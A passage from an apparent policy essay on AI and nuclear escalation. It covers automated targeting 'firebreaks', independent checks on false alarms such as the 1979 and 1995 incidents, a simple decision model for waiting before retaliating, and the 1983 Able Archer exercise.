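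Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A simple firebreak might prevent targeting software from selecting nuclear bases, early-warning radars or certain transmitters without approval from a senior commander. This would work only if the software had an accurate list of those sites. American maps failed to show a school in Minab, and mobile launchers would be much harder to keep track of than a fixed building.

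### Checking a warning and waiting

Independent checks have stopped false alarms before. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the data directly from the radars and satellites, which had detected no missiles, and recognised the mistake within minutes. The check worked because the radars and satellites did not depend on those computers.

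In January 1995, a check failed at an earlier stage when Norway's advance notice to Russia of a scientific rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

A second AI model could serve as another check, but, like the satellite and radar in the earlier example, it would help only if its errors were independent of the first model's. If both were trained on the same simulated attacks, they might make nearly all the same mistakes, and their agreement would make officers more confident without making the warning much more reliable. Officers would still need access to the raw signals and permission to overrule both models.

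Forces that can survive an attack allow leaders to wait for the most reliable check, which is whether any warheads land. Let g be the chance that an alarm is genuine. If it is genuine, firing at once gains G by using missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. If it is false, firing starts a nuclear war by mistake, at a cost of M. Waiting is better when

gG < (1 − g)M.

The values in this example are invented, and M is 1,000 throughout. If the state would lose its whole deterrent by waiting, G might be 200, and the state should fire if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the alarm is genuine. If its submarines would survive, G might be only 5, and the state should wait unless it is more than 99.5 per cent sure. The wartime alarm in the earlier example was 91 per cent likely to be genuine, so a state that feared losing its whole deterrent would fire on it, while a state with safe submarines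 would wait.

Britain has said since the 1990s that its submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire, which shows that a nuclear power can keep its forces at lower readiness in peacetime. Kimball wants other states to move away from prompt retaliation too, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. China appears to be moving the other way with its preparations for launch on warning. If AI made submarines easier to find, G would rise and waiting would become harder even for Britain.

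After the first nuclear explosion, waiting may be the only constraint left on escalation. Leaders with secure forces could take a day to find out what had happened and contact the enemy, if enough of both sides' nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) survived. There is little evidence that they would wait. In Proud Prophet, a secret American war game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes by NATO failed to make the Soviet side stop, and the game ended in an all-out exchange. This was only one game, and Americans played both sides, so real Soviet leaders might have acted differently.

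### Safeguards that alarm the other side

Some constraints make a state safer in ways that frighten its rival. Secrecy protects nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers, but it also hides whether people still control those systems. A bunker can let leaders wait before responding to an attack, but it can also help them survive a nuclear war they plan to start. New warning satellites may prevent a false alarm, but they may also help find the rival's mobile missiles. Resilience plans such as the AGI Rideout strategy have the same problem when they protect AI projects that a rival fears.

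A government still needs to protect its deterrent, because a vulnerable one is dangerous too, but it can favour measures that help it survive an attack and add little to its ability to strike first. Extra communications links for submarines would do this better than satellites that track enemy launchers. The government can also explain a measure before the other side discovers it, and make changes in calm periods. Taking a warning network offline to install new software might be routine in peacetime but look like preparation for war during a crisis over Taiwan.

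In November 1983, when Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, using new message formats and periods of radio silence. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but the procedures that kept NATO's messages secure also made it harder for Soviet intelligence to tell that this was only an exercise.
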